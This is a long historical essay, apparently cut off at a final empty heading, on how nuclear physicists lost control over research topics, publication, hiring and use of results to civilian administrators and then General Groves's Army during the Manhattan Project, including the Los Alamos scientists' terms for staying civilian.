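# The Army takeover of the Manhattan Project, scientists' control over their research, and what it suggests for AI labs and governments

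## What did nuclear scientists control before the Army came?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. University physicists had started the research in 1939, persuaded the government to fund it, and kept their most sensitive results out of journals before anyone in the military told them to. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) uses the project as a reference case for new technologies such as artificial intelligence, but warns that the next case may go differently.

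Control over research means deciding what to study, which methods to use, who works on it, what they may share or publish, and how the results are used. A physicist may have complete freedom over methods but no say over how the results are used. The nuclear physicists lost control of these five decisions at different times and to different people.

### Why physics alone could not make a bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, bombarded uranium with neutrons (the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus) and found that this produced much lighter elements. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, a process called fission. Each fission releases energy and an average of about 2.5 neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction grows if each fission causes more than one new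 fission on average, and dies away if it causes fewer than one. If the number of fissions doubles at every step, about eighty steps are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. In early 1939 nobody knew whether uranium released enough neutrons for a growing chain reaction, so physicists first had to count them.

A few physicists with borrowed equipment could find out whether a chain reaction was likely, but they needed a government's support to build a weapon. Ordinary uranium will not explode, because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which splits readily. A bomb needs either highly concentrated uranium-235 or plutonium. The two forms of uranium are chemically identical, and separating them takes enormous plants. Plutonium is an element that forms from uranium-238 inside a nuclear reactor,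 which runs a controlled chain reaction and uses a "moderator" such as graphite to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons cause more fissions. Ord puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion, about two thirds of it for construction and only about 8 percent for scientific work. At its peak in June 1944, the programme employed around 125,000 people.

### Who decided what in early 1939

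Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, had no job when he ran one of the key experiments for about $2,000. He had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions for more than five years. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) describes borrowing the money from an inventor friend, renting a gram of radium with it, and getting permission to work at Columbia University in New York for three months. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn, who had already built the detector, saw neutrons coming out of uranium in a single afternoon. On another floor, Enrico Fermi, the Italian Nobel laureate who led nuclear physics at Columbia, got the same result by a different method.

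Physicists chose their own research questions and methods. The head of department decided whom to let into the building, and authors decided when to publish, subject to a journal's editor. Scientists had little control over how their results were used, as Szilard had already found. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the chain reaction because he feared what it might lead to. British law allowed a patent to stay secret only if the government owned it, so he gave his to the Admiralty, the navy ministry, without payment.

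### The physicists start the secrecy themselves

Around the end of January 1939 Szilard asked Fermi, through their colleague Isidor Rabi, to keep the fission work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a fission team in Paris, that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed to withhold their results. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on the participants' papers and interviews, the French heard nothing for weeks and assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. They published a note in *Nature* on 18 March reporting that fission releases neutrons.

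The Columbia physicists had submitted their own papers on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. At a meeting in Washington a few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for withholding the papers from publication. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go with the majority. Then they learned of the French note, and Fermi decided they should publish because there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed because the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their papers, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, since otherwise they would be reading his results without sharing their own.

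On 31 March, Szilard's group cabled a fairly practical plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish the date of each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist then visiting the United States, objected on principle because he believed that science had to be completely open and stand above national disputes. Ord distinguishes this objection from the resistance of Fermi and Joliot-Curie, who had discoveries of their own to publish. Bohr also doubted that fission would ever produce a devastating explosion. He still went along with the plan, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with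 him before publishing anything.

Joliot-Curie refused in the first week of April. He cited an American press release that seemed to show the news was already out, but Weart found several other motives. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team could hardly imagine everyone keeping such a pact, especially when its only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The team also expected to lose credit and research money to whoever broke it. They thought a bomb was remote, and they were right about the kind people then had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. It was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments. George Pegram,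 who chaired physics at Columbia, had by then decided that secrecy was hopeless and released the American papers.

A voluntary ban like this fails if one capable group stays out, and Szilard had nothing to offer the French or threaten them with. The war led physicists in Britain, France and Germany to stop publishing on fission after September 1939, but Americans continued.

Szilard tried again to keep research secret, starting with what he could control. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper in which he calculated that a reactor of graphite and uranium should work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. That spring Fermi and Anderson also found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a usable moderator. Fermi lost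 his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. Then in late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he predicted that neutrons would turn uranium-238 into a new element, plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner didn't realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed to delay the paper.

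It is hard to know how much the silence achieved. Weart thinks publishing the graphite figure might have changed the course of the war, because German physicists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* that same year, and that the countries that stood to gain from it apparently did not notice.

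On 15 June 1940 the journal printed a paper on the first step towards plutonium by two Berkeley scientists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had not seen the connection with bombs. Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was organising a censorship scheme through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The government's official history of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates his proposal to April 1940; Weart puts it around the start of June. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who mailed them to a small subcommittee and told the editors its decision. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would get credit. Nearly everyone complied, although the scheme had no legal force.

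Weart describes it as the work of physicists with no government participation. That is almost right, but the Smyth Report lists Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards and the government's uranium committee, as a member of the subcommittee. In 1954, Fermi said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started the secrecy, and that Szilard was mostly responsible.

### Why they turned to the government

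By this time, Szilard and his friends had been asking Washington for help for more than a year. Pegram arranged for Fermi to brief the Navy in March 1939, but the Navy asked only to be kept informed. In July, Szilard's calculations made graphite look promising. A proper test seemed to need perhaps 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium, which the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* says would have cost around $35,000. Columbia was reluctant, and the Navy replied that it had almost no means of supporting such research.

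The other motive was fear of Germany. Szilard and Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, worried that the Germans would buy up uranium from the Belgian Congo, and they went to see Albert Einstein because he knew the Belgian queen. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, advised them to write to President Roosevelt instead. Szilard drafted the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein signed it, and Sachs delivered it on 11 October. Roosevelt responded by setting up the Uranium Committee, with Briggs as chairman and one officer each from the Army and the Navy.

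The physicists went to the Uranium Committee's first meeting, on 21 October, to get the government's blessing, which they hoped would help them raise money from foundations. They had not planned to ask for public money, but the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 including the experiments to follow. Adamson then argued at length that morale wins wars and weapons do not. Wigner, normally the politest of the group, wondered whether in that case the Army's budget should be cut. Adamson told them they could have the $2,000. A few days earlier, Szilard had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him the graphite, but it would only sell it.

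The Army and Navy transferred the first $6,000 in February 1940. By then Szilard was so impatient that he proposed telling the government he would publish a paper he had written unless it asked him not to and did something about uranium. Einstein mentioned the paper in a letter that Sachs forwarded to Roosevelt in March. When Briggs planned the next meeting, he at first wanted to leave out Szilard and Fermi because the subject was secret. Both did attend the meeting, on 27 April, where an admiral suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

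The foreign-born scientists fared worse in June. Briggs convened the most active physicists as an advisory group on the 15th and, by Szilard's account, opened the meeting by announcing that the group would dissolve when the meeting ended. He explained that if the work came to nothing, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad to have spent perhaps half a million dollars on the advice of people who were not American citizens of long standing. Fermi and Szilard were not citizens, and Wigner had only recently become one.

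That same month Roosevelt approved a new civilian agency, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), after a ten-minute discussion with Vannevar Bush, who had proposed it. Bush was an electrical engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research foundation. Critics called the NDRC a grab for money and authority by a small group of scientists and engineers, and Bush later agreed that it was. The NDRC took over the Uranium Committee, and Bush dropped its Army and Navy members and added five scientists. He also kept foreign-born scientists off the committee, a policy that the Department of Energy's *National Defense Research Committee* attributes to deference to the Army and Navy.

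The NDRC also adopted the armed services' security rules, since it expected to work mainly for them. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, these rules required classifying sensitive material, clearing every employee, and strict compartmentalization, which means telling each worker only what their task requires. Civilian science administrators introduced them two years before the Army took over. Harold Urey, the Columbia chemist working on uranium separation, was soon under orders not to discuss with Fermi and Szilard the chances of producing uranium-235 in quantity. Szilard later blamed this restriction for delaying the bomb. Army Intelligence was meanwhile investigating Fermi and Szilard, and Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, dates its report on them to 13 August 1940.

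The physicists got rather little money for all this. The NDRC's first uranium contract gave Columbia $40,000 from 1 November 1940 and put Szilard on the payroll at $4,000 a year. By November 1941 the agency had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. Szilard (1944) was still complaining about those two years of inadequate money in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, long after funding had increased.

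### What they had given up by mid-1941

The physicists had completely stopped publishing, by their own choice, because they feared a German bomb. They then lost open discussion between laboratories under rules that came with government funding. That funding also gave the NDRC the final say on what to study. In the spring of 1941, Bush had the National Academy of Sciences review the military importance of the uranium work, and on 18 July the NDRC approved $267,000 based on the review.

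The government was less consistent about which scientists to include. It kept Fermi and Szilard off the main committee but wanted their physics, and when the committee formed technical subcommittees that summer, Fermi chaired the one on theory and Szilard sat on two. The physicists largely kept control of their methods, and the Columbia contract paid for the experiments that Fermi, Szilard and the rest of Briggs's short-lived group had recommended. They had never had a say in the use of a bomb, and in October 1941 Roosevelt limited discussion of atomic policy to six people, none of them a nuclear physicist.

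## How did authority pass from the scientists to the Army?

In the summer of 1941, Vannevar Bush moved up from the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to direct a stronger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which answered directly to the President. The NDRC continued within the OSRD under James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. On 9 October, Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace at the White House to report British findings that a uranium bomb looked feasible. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to start production without further authorization. He also allowed Bush to explore construction needs with the Army.

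The six people allowed to discuss policy were Roosevelt, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. They became known as the Top Policy Group, and from then on any decision about how to use the results was theirs. The physicists had never held that power, but in 1939 and 1940 they had put their case to the President through Sachs. Now they normally had to go through Bush.

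Reed, a physicist who studies the project's records, notes that the official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson place the fundamental decision to go ahead at this meeting. If so, Roosevelt made it before American physicists had finished advising on it. A National Academy of Sciences committee under Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, did not report until 6 November. It concluded that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that plants to separate it would cost $50 million to $100 million.

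*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) describes the resulting division of labour, in which the small group handled general policy and international relations while "notable physicists, chemists, and engineers" handled technical matters. Bush had less say on policy than his seat in the group suggests. When its members met on 16 December 1941, they made clear that international relations belonged to the President and that Bush would handle only technical liaison. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* of September 1944, Bush complained that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill about postwar atomic relations without consulting the American group.

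### Bush reorganizes the research

By late November 1941 Bush had decided that the chance of building a bomb in time for the war justified an all-out effort, and he thought the Uranium Committee, by then called the S-1 Section, was the wrong body to run it. On 28 November the members of the NDRC agreed to give up the uranium work, and the OSRD took it over directly. On 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor, Conant told the S-1 Section how Bush was reorganizing it. Nobody had formally consulted its members, but according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, most of them were strongly in favour. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the report, was a member and so was in a position to know, though he was writing for the government.

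This reorganization took decisions about what to study away from the full committee, which had previously recommended which projects to fund. Briggs and Conant now recommended the scientific contracts, after talking to whichever of three program chiefs was responsible, and Bush made the final decision. Harold Urey at Columbia led the work on heavy water and on two ways of separating uranium-235, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges or by diffusing it through porous barriers. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley led the work on a third way, which used magnets. Compton was responsible for the chain reaction and the theory of the weapon, and Bush's plan let him look into producing plutonium only as an afterthought. A separate Planning Board of engineers, under Eger Murphree of Standard Oil, recommended the engineering contracts and took charge of buying materials and building plants.

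In practice seven people now directed the work: Bush, Conant, Briggs, Murphree and the three program chiefs. Fermi and Szilard had sat on the old committee's subcommittees but had no seat on the new Section. The program chiefs were scientists with a good deal of power over other scientists. In mid-January 1942 Compton decided to concentrate his part of the work at Chicago, in what became the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab). That spring Fermi's group left Columbia for Chicago with its equipment.

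The laboratories also did not fully control who could work on the project, because the armed services checked people's backgrounds. Early in 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton himself because he had signed petitions it thought too radical. Bush overrode the Navy in a letter of 28 February (reproduced in Wellerstein, *Documents from Restricted Data*), more than five months before the Army set up its Manhattan District. Newspapers and journals had already speculated about the subject, so Bush thought a scientist who was a possible security risk might do less harm inside the project, under a secrecy oath and observation. He added that if a bomb came within reach, it would be well to put under "thorough control practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

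### Why Bush wanted the Army

Bush told the Top Policy Group in December 1941 that the Army should take over when full-scale construction began. In a letter of 9 March 1942 he went further and proposed turning "the whole matter" over to the War Department once production plants were under way, which he expected to happen that summer. Roosevelt answered two days later that he had no objection, as long as Bush was certain the War Department had provided for "absolute secrecy" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). Army officers began attending S-1 meetings that month.

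The most obvious reason for the transfer was that the project needed construction, which was the regular work of the Army's Corps of Engineers, while the OSRD was a small organization staffed largely by academics. General Groves later gave a reason less flattering to the scientists in the Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. He thought Bush and Conant felt that the scientists were reaching a "doodling stage", in which they would keep improving their knowledge and never settle on a design.

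Cost was another reason to turn to the Army. In February 1942 Conant thought that research on all five methods of making bomb material could continue to the end of the year for between $10 million and $17 million. The five were Urey's and Lawrence's three separation methods and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium, one with graphite and one with heavy water. Conant hoped that one method would prove best by July. By 14 May none had, and he estimated that taking all five into production would mean committing $500 million. The Corps already controlled construction funds it could use, and by December 1942 it had made $85 million of them available.

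Bush also needed priority over other war work for scarce materials and people. He and Conant warned in June 1942 that the programme could not go quickly without interfering with other important work. In December, the Military Policy Committee, which the government had by then set up to direct the project, warned in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) that without the highest priorities, delays might make it inadvisable to continue the project for use in the war at all.

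F. G. Gosling, in the official history *The Manhattan Project*, adds that the need for security was a reason to place the programme within one of the armed forces. Of the four reasons, only security applied as much to a university laboratory as to a factory. Wellerstein argues that officials came to read Roosevelt's two words about secrecy as a mandate for unprecedented measures, including hiding the project's existence.

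### The Army gets the plants, June to September 1942

In May 1942 Conant suggested that the S-1 Section meet to discuss the whole programme, since until then its members had mostly talked to him and Briggs about their own parts of it. Bush responded by replacing the Section with a smaller S-1 Executive Committee of Conant, Briggs, Compton, Lawrence, Murphree and Urey. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, Conant himself recommended the smaller committee because the Section was too large to act or to be secure, though the Smyth Report leaves the impression that Bush answered a request for wider discussion by narrowing the group. Five other scientists, including Smyth, went from members to consultants before the Army had any authority over research.

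On 13 June Bush and Conant sent the Top Policy Group a plan that Reed puts at $85 million, and Roosevelt approved it on the 17th. The plan gave the Army process development, engineering design, the purchase of materials and the choice of sites, with about $54 million. The OSRD kept university research and the pilot plants, with about $30 million. Scientists still chose how to run an experiment, but the Army would decide how to turn a laboratory process into a factory.

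The scientists on the S-1 Executive Committee still voted on recommendations for the OSRD's half of the project. The majority decided, Conant voted only to break a tie, and Bush, who alone could commit OSRD money, usually accepted the recommendations. Even so, according to Gosling, research scientists dominated the effort until this arrangement and played a supporting role after it.

The day after Roosevelt's approval, the Chief of Engineers told Colonel James Marshall to form a new engineer district for the work. The Army established it as the Manhattan District on 13 August. By Groves's account, little happened that summer. He remembered that Lawrence wanted the plants near Berkeley, Compton near Chicago and Urey near New York, and that they had nobody to settle it. Bush and Conant liked Marshall but wanted someone more forceful. Bush hoped for General Wilhelm Styer, who had been following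 the project for the Army, but Styer didn't want the job and his superior didn't want to lose him.

On 17 September the Army appointed Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Nobody had told Bush about the appointment when Groves came to introduce himself, and the meeting went badly. Bush had arranged for the Army to join the project, but he could not choose the officer who would run it. Within two days Groves had acted to obtain the site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority rating for materials.

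### What the Military Policy Committee decided

On 23 September Stimson, Marshall, Bush, Conant and several generals met and created the Military Policy Committee. Bush was chairman, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were Styer for the Army and Rear Admiral William Purnell for the Navy. Groves sat with the committee and carried out its decisions. The committee's remit covered every phase of developing and manufacturing the bomb, and plans for using it. The Top Policy Group kept authority over broad policy.

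According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush hoped the committee would give scientists better access to decisions than they had when the Army and the OSRD ran parallel organizations. It gave Bush and Conant a regular say over the Army's half of the programme, but no working nuclear scientist had a seat on it. Compton, Lawrence and Urey could advise through the S-1 Executive Committee, which met about once a month, usually with Groves present. Its recommendations were not binding, but Bush and Groves usually followed them.

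The Military Policy Committee settled many questions about methods. Its *MPC Minutes* (1942) record that on 12 November 1942 it ruled out a centrifuge plant for the time being and approved an electromagnetic plant to make a tenth of a kilogram a day and a reactor plant to make one kilogram a day. It also decided to replace the engineering firm Stone & Webster with DuPont at Chicago. Scientists had a formal part in one of its decisions that day. Before the Kellogg Company could engineer a diffusion plant, it had to satisfy the S-1 Committee of its scientific ability and Groves of its engineering ability.

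Six days later Groves's side brought in a panel of engineers with industrial experience to review everything from a manufacturing standpoint. They ranked diffusion best overall. They doubted the electromagnetic method, which at its current capacity would need at least 22,000 cells to make a kilogram a day, and recommended a pilot plant of only 110. On 10 December the Military Policy Committee accepted a diffusion plant of 4,600 units but departed from the engineers' advice on Lawrence's electromagnetic method, ordering a larger plant than they had recommended, with 500 tanks.

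The Department of Energy's *Vannevar Bush* compares the committee to a company's board of directors, with Groves as the vice president in charge of operations. The committee came to depend on Groves, even though it supervised him. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965), Groves recalled that Bush opposed replacing Styer on the committee towards the end of the war, saying that Groves knew so much more about the work that the members had become "completely ineffective in every way". Groves disagreed, pointing out that they could still go to Stimson or the President and have him relieved. That was a real but blunt power. Groves was also speaking twenty years later, about a committee that had largely left him alone. He added that Conant spent about half his time advising the project and knew of every important decision in his field, either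 beforehand or immediately afterwards.

### The research contracts follow in 1943

By December 1942 the project was far enough along for the Army to take over the research too. The OSRD ended its contracts with universities and companies, and the Manhattan District took them over. The formal transfer took effect on 1 May 1943. The Army now paid for the experiments as well as the factories, and the OSRD's authority to commit money to research, which Bush had usually exercised on the scientists' advice, passed to the Manhattan District. The OSRD signed a few later contracts, but only where the Army wanted to hide its interest in a subject. The S-1 Executive Committee last met in September 1943, though nobody formally dissolved it.

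That June, *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) described the scientists as working under Groves's direction and under "very special restrictions". Roosevelt asked Groves to thank them for their willingness to accept the dangers and personal sacrifices. In July Groves formally appointed Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman as his scientific advisers, a role they had already held informally.

All this happened early in the programme, as the appropriations show. The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* gives totals of $0.5 million under the NDRC, $14.6 million under the OSRD and $2.2 billion under the Manhattan District. (Ord's lower figure of $1.83 billion is for the programme's cost.) Civilian agencies had less than 1 percent of the money, yet they were in charge when the government committed itself to the bomb and drew up the first plan for the plants.

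### Was it a takeover?

The Army's own official history, from the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985), has a section on the Top Policy Group headed "Preparing for Army Take Over". But Bush proposed the transfer, got the President's approval and negotiated the terms, so the Army did not seize the project from an unwilling OSRD.

Groves denied that anyone had planned for the Army to control as much as it eventually did. By his account, Styer assured him that the experimental work was finished, and Groves's job would be to draw up the final blueprints, then build, staff and operate the plants. He said nobody expected him to make the big decisions or take charge of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He attributed the Army's wider control partly to his own character, which he described as "domineering" and "brash".

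Bush's request to hand over "the whole matter" is hard to reconcile with this, though the June 1942 division of work is consistent with it. Both accounts can be true if Bush expected the science to be nearly complete by the time work on the plants began. But it was far from complete. By Groves's account, engineers designed the chemical plant for extracting plutonium when scientists had made only about a millionth of a pound of it. Groves, who was in charge of construction from September 1942, would therefore have to settle scientific questions while building the plant.

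Groves's timetable then changed how the project made technical decisions. He insisted on choosing among the production processes by late 1942, and his rule was to make a decision whenever waiting would delay the project, however little data there was. On his first visit to Chicago, he cut the four or five proposals for cooling the reactor to two within about an hour. He favoured helium, but after DuPont investigated it, the project went back to water. The Army also took over the research contracts from the OSRD, brought in large engineering firms and enforced secrecy much more strictly.

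The scientists had already lost some control for other reasons. The NDRC introduced compartmentalization in 1940. Roosevelt took policy out of general discussion in October 1941. Bush stopped consulting the full committee about contracts that December, and Compton moved Fermi's group to Chicago.

Szilard thought the trouble began before the Army took over. In February 1944 he traced it to the first committee in October 1939 and to administrators who had the wrong attitude towards the scientists whose discoveries they depended on. According to Groves, Conant warned him when he took over to expect problems with Szilard, who had wanted scientists to run the project and resented Conant and Bush because they weren't nuclear physicists. Groves disliked Szilard and told this story long afterwards, but it agrees with Szilard's own view that the physicists had already lost the project to Bush and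 Conant.

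## Why did the Los Alamos scientists stay civilians?

When the Army took charge of the production plants in 1942, the laboratory that would design the bomb did not exist yet. Groups at several universities were doing the physics under J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley. Groves wanted to bring them together in one isolated place. As director he picked Oppenheimer, who had never chaired a physics department. In November the two men chose a boys' school on a mesa at Los Alamos, New Mexico, as the site.

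Groves also wanted the scientists to serve in uniform. Oppenheimer at first agreed, according to *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* (Seidel, 1993). He was willing to take a commission himself. The editorial commentary in Oppenheimer's *Letters and Recollections* (1980) calls him "a minority of one" on this among his advisers and the colleagues he was recruiting. But he wanted civilian arrangements for pay and purchasing. In December he told Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist then working on radar, that he was trying to get the laboratory an OSRD contract, with a university such as Harvard as the nominal contractor.

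### The physicists state their terms

On 30 January 1943 Oppenheimer met four physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Isidor Rabi, Robert Bacher and Luis Alvarez worked at the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rabi was deputy director. Edwin McMillan, from Berkeley, was already helping to plan Los Alamos. Bacher asked Oppenheimer who would have final authority over Los Alamos. Bacher recalled that "it took some time to get it out of him", and that the answer horrified them.

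Two days later Oppenheimer reported to Conant, who had heard the start of the discussion. Rabi, with the others' agreement, had drawn up conditions that he called indispensable. The main condition was that the laboratory must not be military. The scientists thought that a staff split between officers and civilians would quarrel and that morale would collapse. More important, if military superiors gave an order on any question, the whole laboratory would have to obey and would "lose its scientific autonomy". Oppenheimer had tried and failed to persuade them that this would never happen.

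The physicists also wanted the laboratory to decide which secrecy measures to apply and the Army to carry them out. Oppenheimer fully agreed, because he thought scientists would not cooperate otherwise. The physicists' other demands were practical. They wanted to buy equipment through OSRD contracts as well as the Army, and to have priority in hiring a few people they urgently needed, starting with an experienced purchasing officer.

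Oppenheimer told Conant that, because of the "solidarity of physicists", he would lose more than the MIT group if these terms were refused. Many who had already planned to come would reconsider, or would arrive with misgivings that made them less useful. He thought he could have made a laboratory work "more or less" without the conditions, so he was threatening a serious delay. Bush agreed with all the demands but left the matter to Groves. He also refused to ask other laboratories to release anyone until the dispute was settled, which gave Groves a further reason to settle it.

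### What Groves and Conant offered

Conant and Groves replied in a letter of 25 February, which they wrote at Oppenheimer's request, as Gosling notes in *The Manhattan Project*. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), on OSRD stationery, told him he could show it to people he was trying to recruit, so it was partly a recruiting document as well as a set of rules.

They began with the laboratory's purpose, which was to develop and manufacture "an instrument of war", and then divided its operation into two periods. The laboratory would be strictly civilian during the first, while its work consisted of experimental studies. The University of California would employ the staff under a contract with the War Department, on terms much like the OSRD's and with practically the same rules on draft deferment. The university had little power under this contract. Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*,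 a study of Oppenheimer's authority as a scientist, says the university's representatives did not know the project's purpose when they signed, and mostly handled purchasing and other business.

The civilian period was to end when large-scale experiments with dangerous material began, though not before 1 January 1944. From then on the scientific and engineering staff would all be commissioned officers. Groves and Conant gave danger and security as the reasons. They expected to offer commissions to many of the civilians and said nobody would have to accept one, but anyone who refused would presumably have had to leave.

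The letter divided authority between two people, both under the Military Policy Committee and Groves. Oppenheimer, as scientific director, was responsible for reaching the committee's goals as early as possible and for keeping the civilians and their families discreet. He was to take advice from his scientific staff. An Army commanding officer, who reported directly to Groves, was responsible for the soldiers, the housing, the guards and keeping out trespassers. The guards were to maintain the secrecy precautions "deemed necessary by the Scientific Director", which was almost exactly what the physicists had asked for.

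Groves and Conant were vaguer about whom Oppenheimer answered to. They required only that he tell them what they needed to know for their own work. Groves later said that in practice, "although not on paper", the chain of command ran directly from him to Oppenheimer.

Conant was also to be available at any time to help settle scientific policies and research programmes, and through him "complete access to the scientific world is guaranteed". The promise did not give Los Alamos free access to the rest of the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer had to wait until November 1943 for permission to visit the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, although he needed to know when their material would arrive.

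Oppenheimer had tried to go further and move the laboratory to the OSRD. On 26 February he told Rabi that he had made a "strong and extremely painful attempt" in Washington and "did not get to first base". Bush thought the OSRD was in too weak a position to take on the responsibility. Rabi's doubts went beyond military status. He had called the bomb "the culmination of three centuries of physics". Oppenheimer replied that he would take a different stand if he agreed, but he saw it mainly as a weapon and did not think the Nazis left them any choice about building it. Rather than ask Rabi to join, he asked him to persuade Bethe and Bacher.

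### Why Groves gave ground

Very few people could do the work. In early November, Oppenheimer (1942) asked Conant for Bacher and two other experimentalists, Raymond Herb and Franz Kurie, and wrote that nobody already on the project had their qualifications. Groves needed people like them more than they needed him. According to Thorpe, Groves once warned Lawrence that Lawrence's reputation was at stake. Lawrence, who had a Nobel Prize, answered that his reputation was already made and that Groves's depended on the project.

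These people also knew one another, so Groves could not easily deal with them one at a time. Norman Ramsey, a younger physicist on leave from Columbia, would come if Rabi came. Rabi had influence over Bethe and Bacher, who had influence over many others. Oppenheimer preferred to hire people he knew, because he thought a small isolated group could not work without some "warmth and trust in personal relations".

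They could also turn Groves down without shirking the war effort, since most of them already had important military research to do. Bethe and Bacher were developing radar at MIT under a civilian agency. They had dealt with Army officers there and, according to Seidel, both thought a military regime would be too inflexible for designing a bomb.

Junior scientists and technicians had much less choice. As the laboratory grew, the Army brought in members of its Special Engineer Detachment, many of whom had been in college when they enlisted or were drafted. Thorpe puts the military share of the staff at about 5 percent in August 1943 and half in August 1945. A visiting psychiatrist found that the soldiers complained most about being paid less than civilians for the same work. He also reported that they felt the Army pampered civilians for fear they would leave, which the soldiers could not do.

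### Who came and who left

Oppenheimer then took the letter around the country to recruit scientists. Bethe joined as head of the theoretical division. On 28 April, Oppenheimer offered to put Bacher in charge of all experimental physics and promised that neither he nor the laboratory's governing board would interfere with Bacher's freedom of action. Bacher accepted, and his acceptance letter included a resignation that would take effect the day the Army took over the laboratory. Rabi stayed at MIT and became a consultant.

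Of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer tried to recruit, Seidel counts only 15 who came. Oppenheimer had asked Conant for three experimentalists, and only Bacher came. It is hard to say how many of the others stayed away because of the Army. Lawrence would not release Kurie, and John van Vleck stayed at Harvard even though Conant was its president. Other war work let physicists bargain with Groves, but it also kept many of them from coming on any terms.

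Edward Condon, whom Oppenheimer had brought from Westinghouse as his deputy, lasted only a few weeks. He objected to compartmentalization, which he believed would prevent effective contact with the other laboratories Los Alamos depended on. He resigned on 26 April, telling Oppenheimer that the policy left him doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back", as Seidel reports in *Here's your damned organization chart*. His resignation did not change the policy, whereas Bacher's conditional resignation meant that Groves would lose a division head as soon as he put the scientists into uniform.

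That moment never came. January 1944 passed, and Bacher believed that Groves never raised the question again. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that later took over the programme, found no evidence that he did. Bacher stayed until the end of the war.

Thorpe argues that Groves no longer needed to put the scientists in uniform, because compartmentalization let him fix each one's place in the organization. This argument fits the rest of the project better than it fits Los Alamos, where scientists were unusually free to talk to one another. At Los Alamos, Groves could rely on the fences and on Oppenheimer, whom he had chosen. He also had little to gain from fighting with scientists who were already working as hard as he could want.

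But Groves never gave up the right to militarize the laboratory, and its leaders kept this in mind. Night patrols picked up about thirty secret papers a week that scientists had left out. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer and other laboratory officials worried that such lapses would lead the Army to take control of security inside the laboratory.

### Free discussion inside the fence

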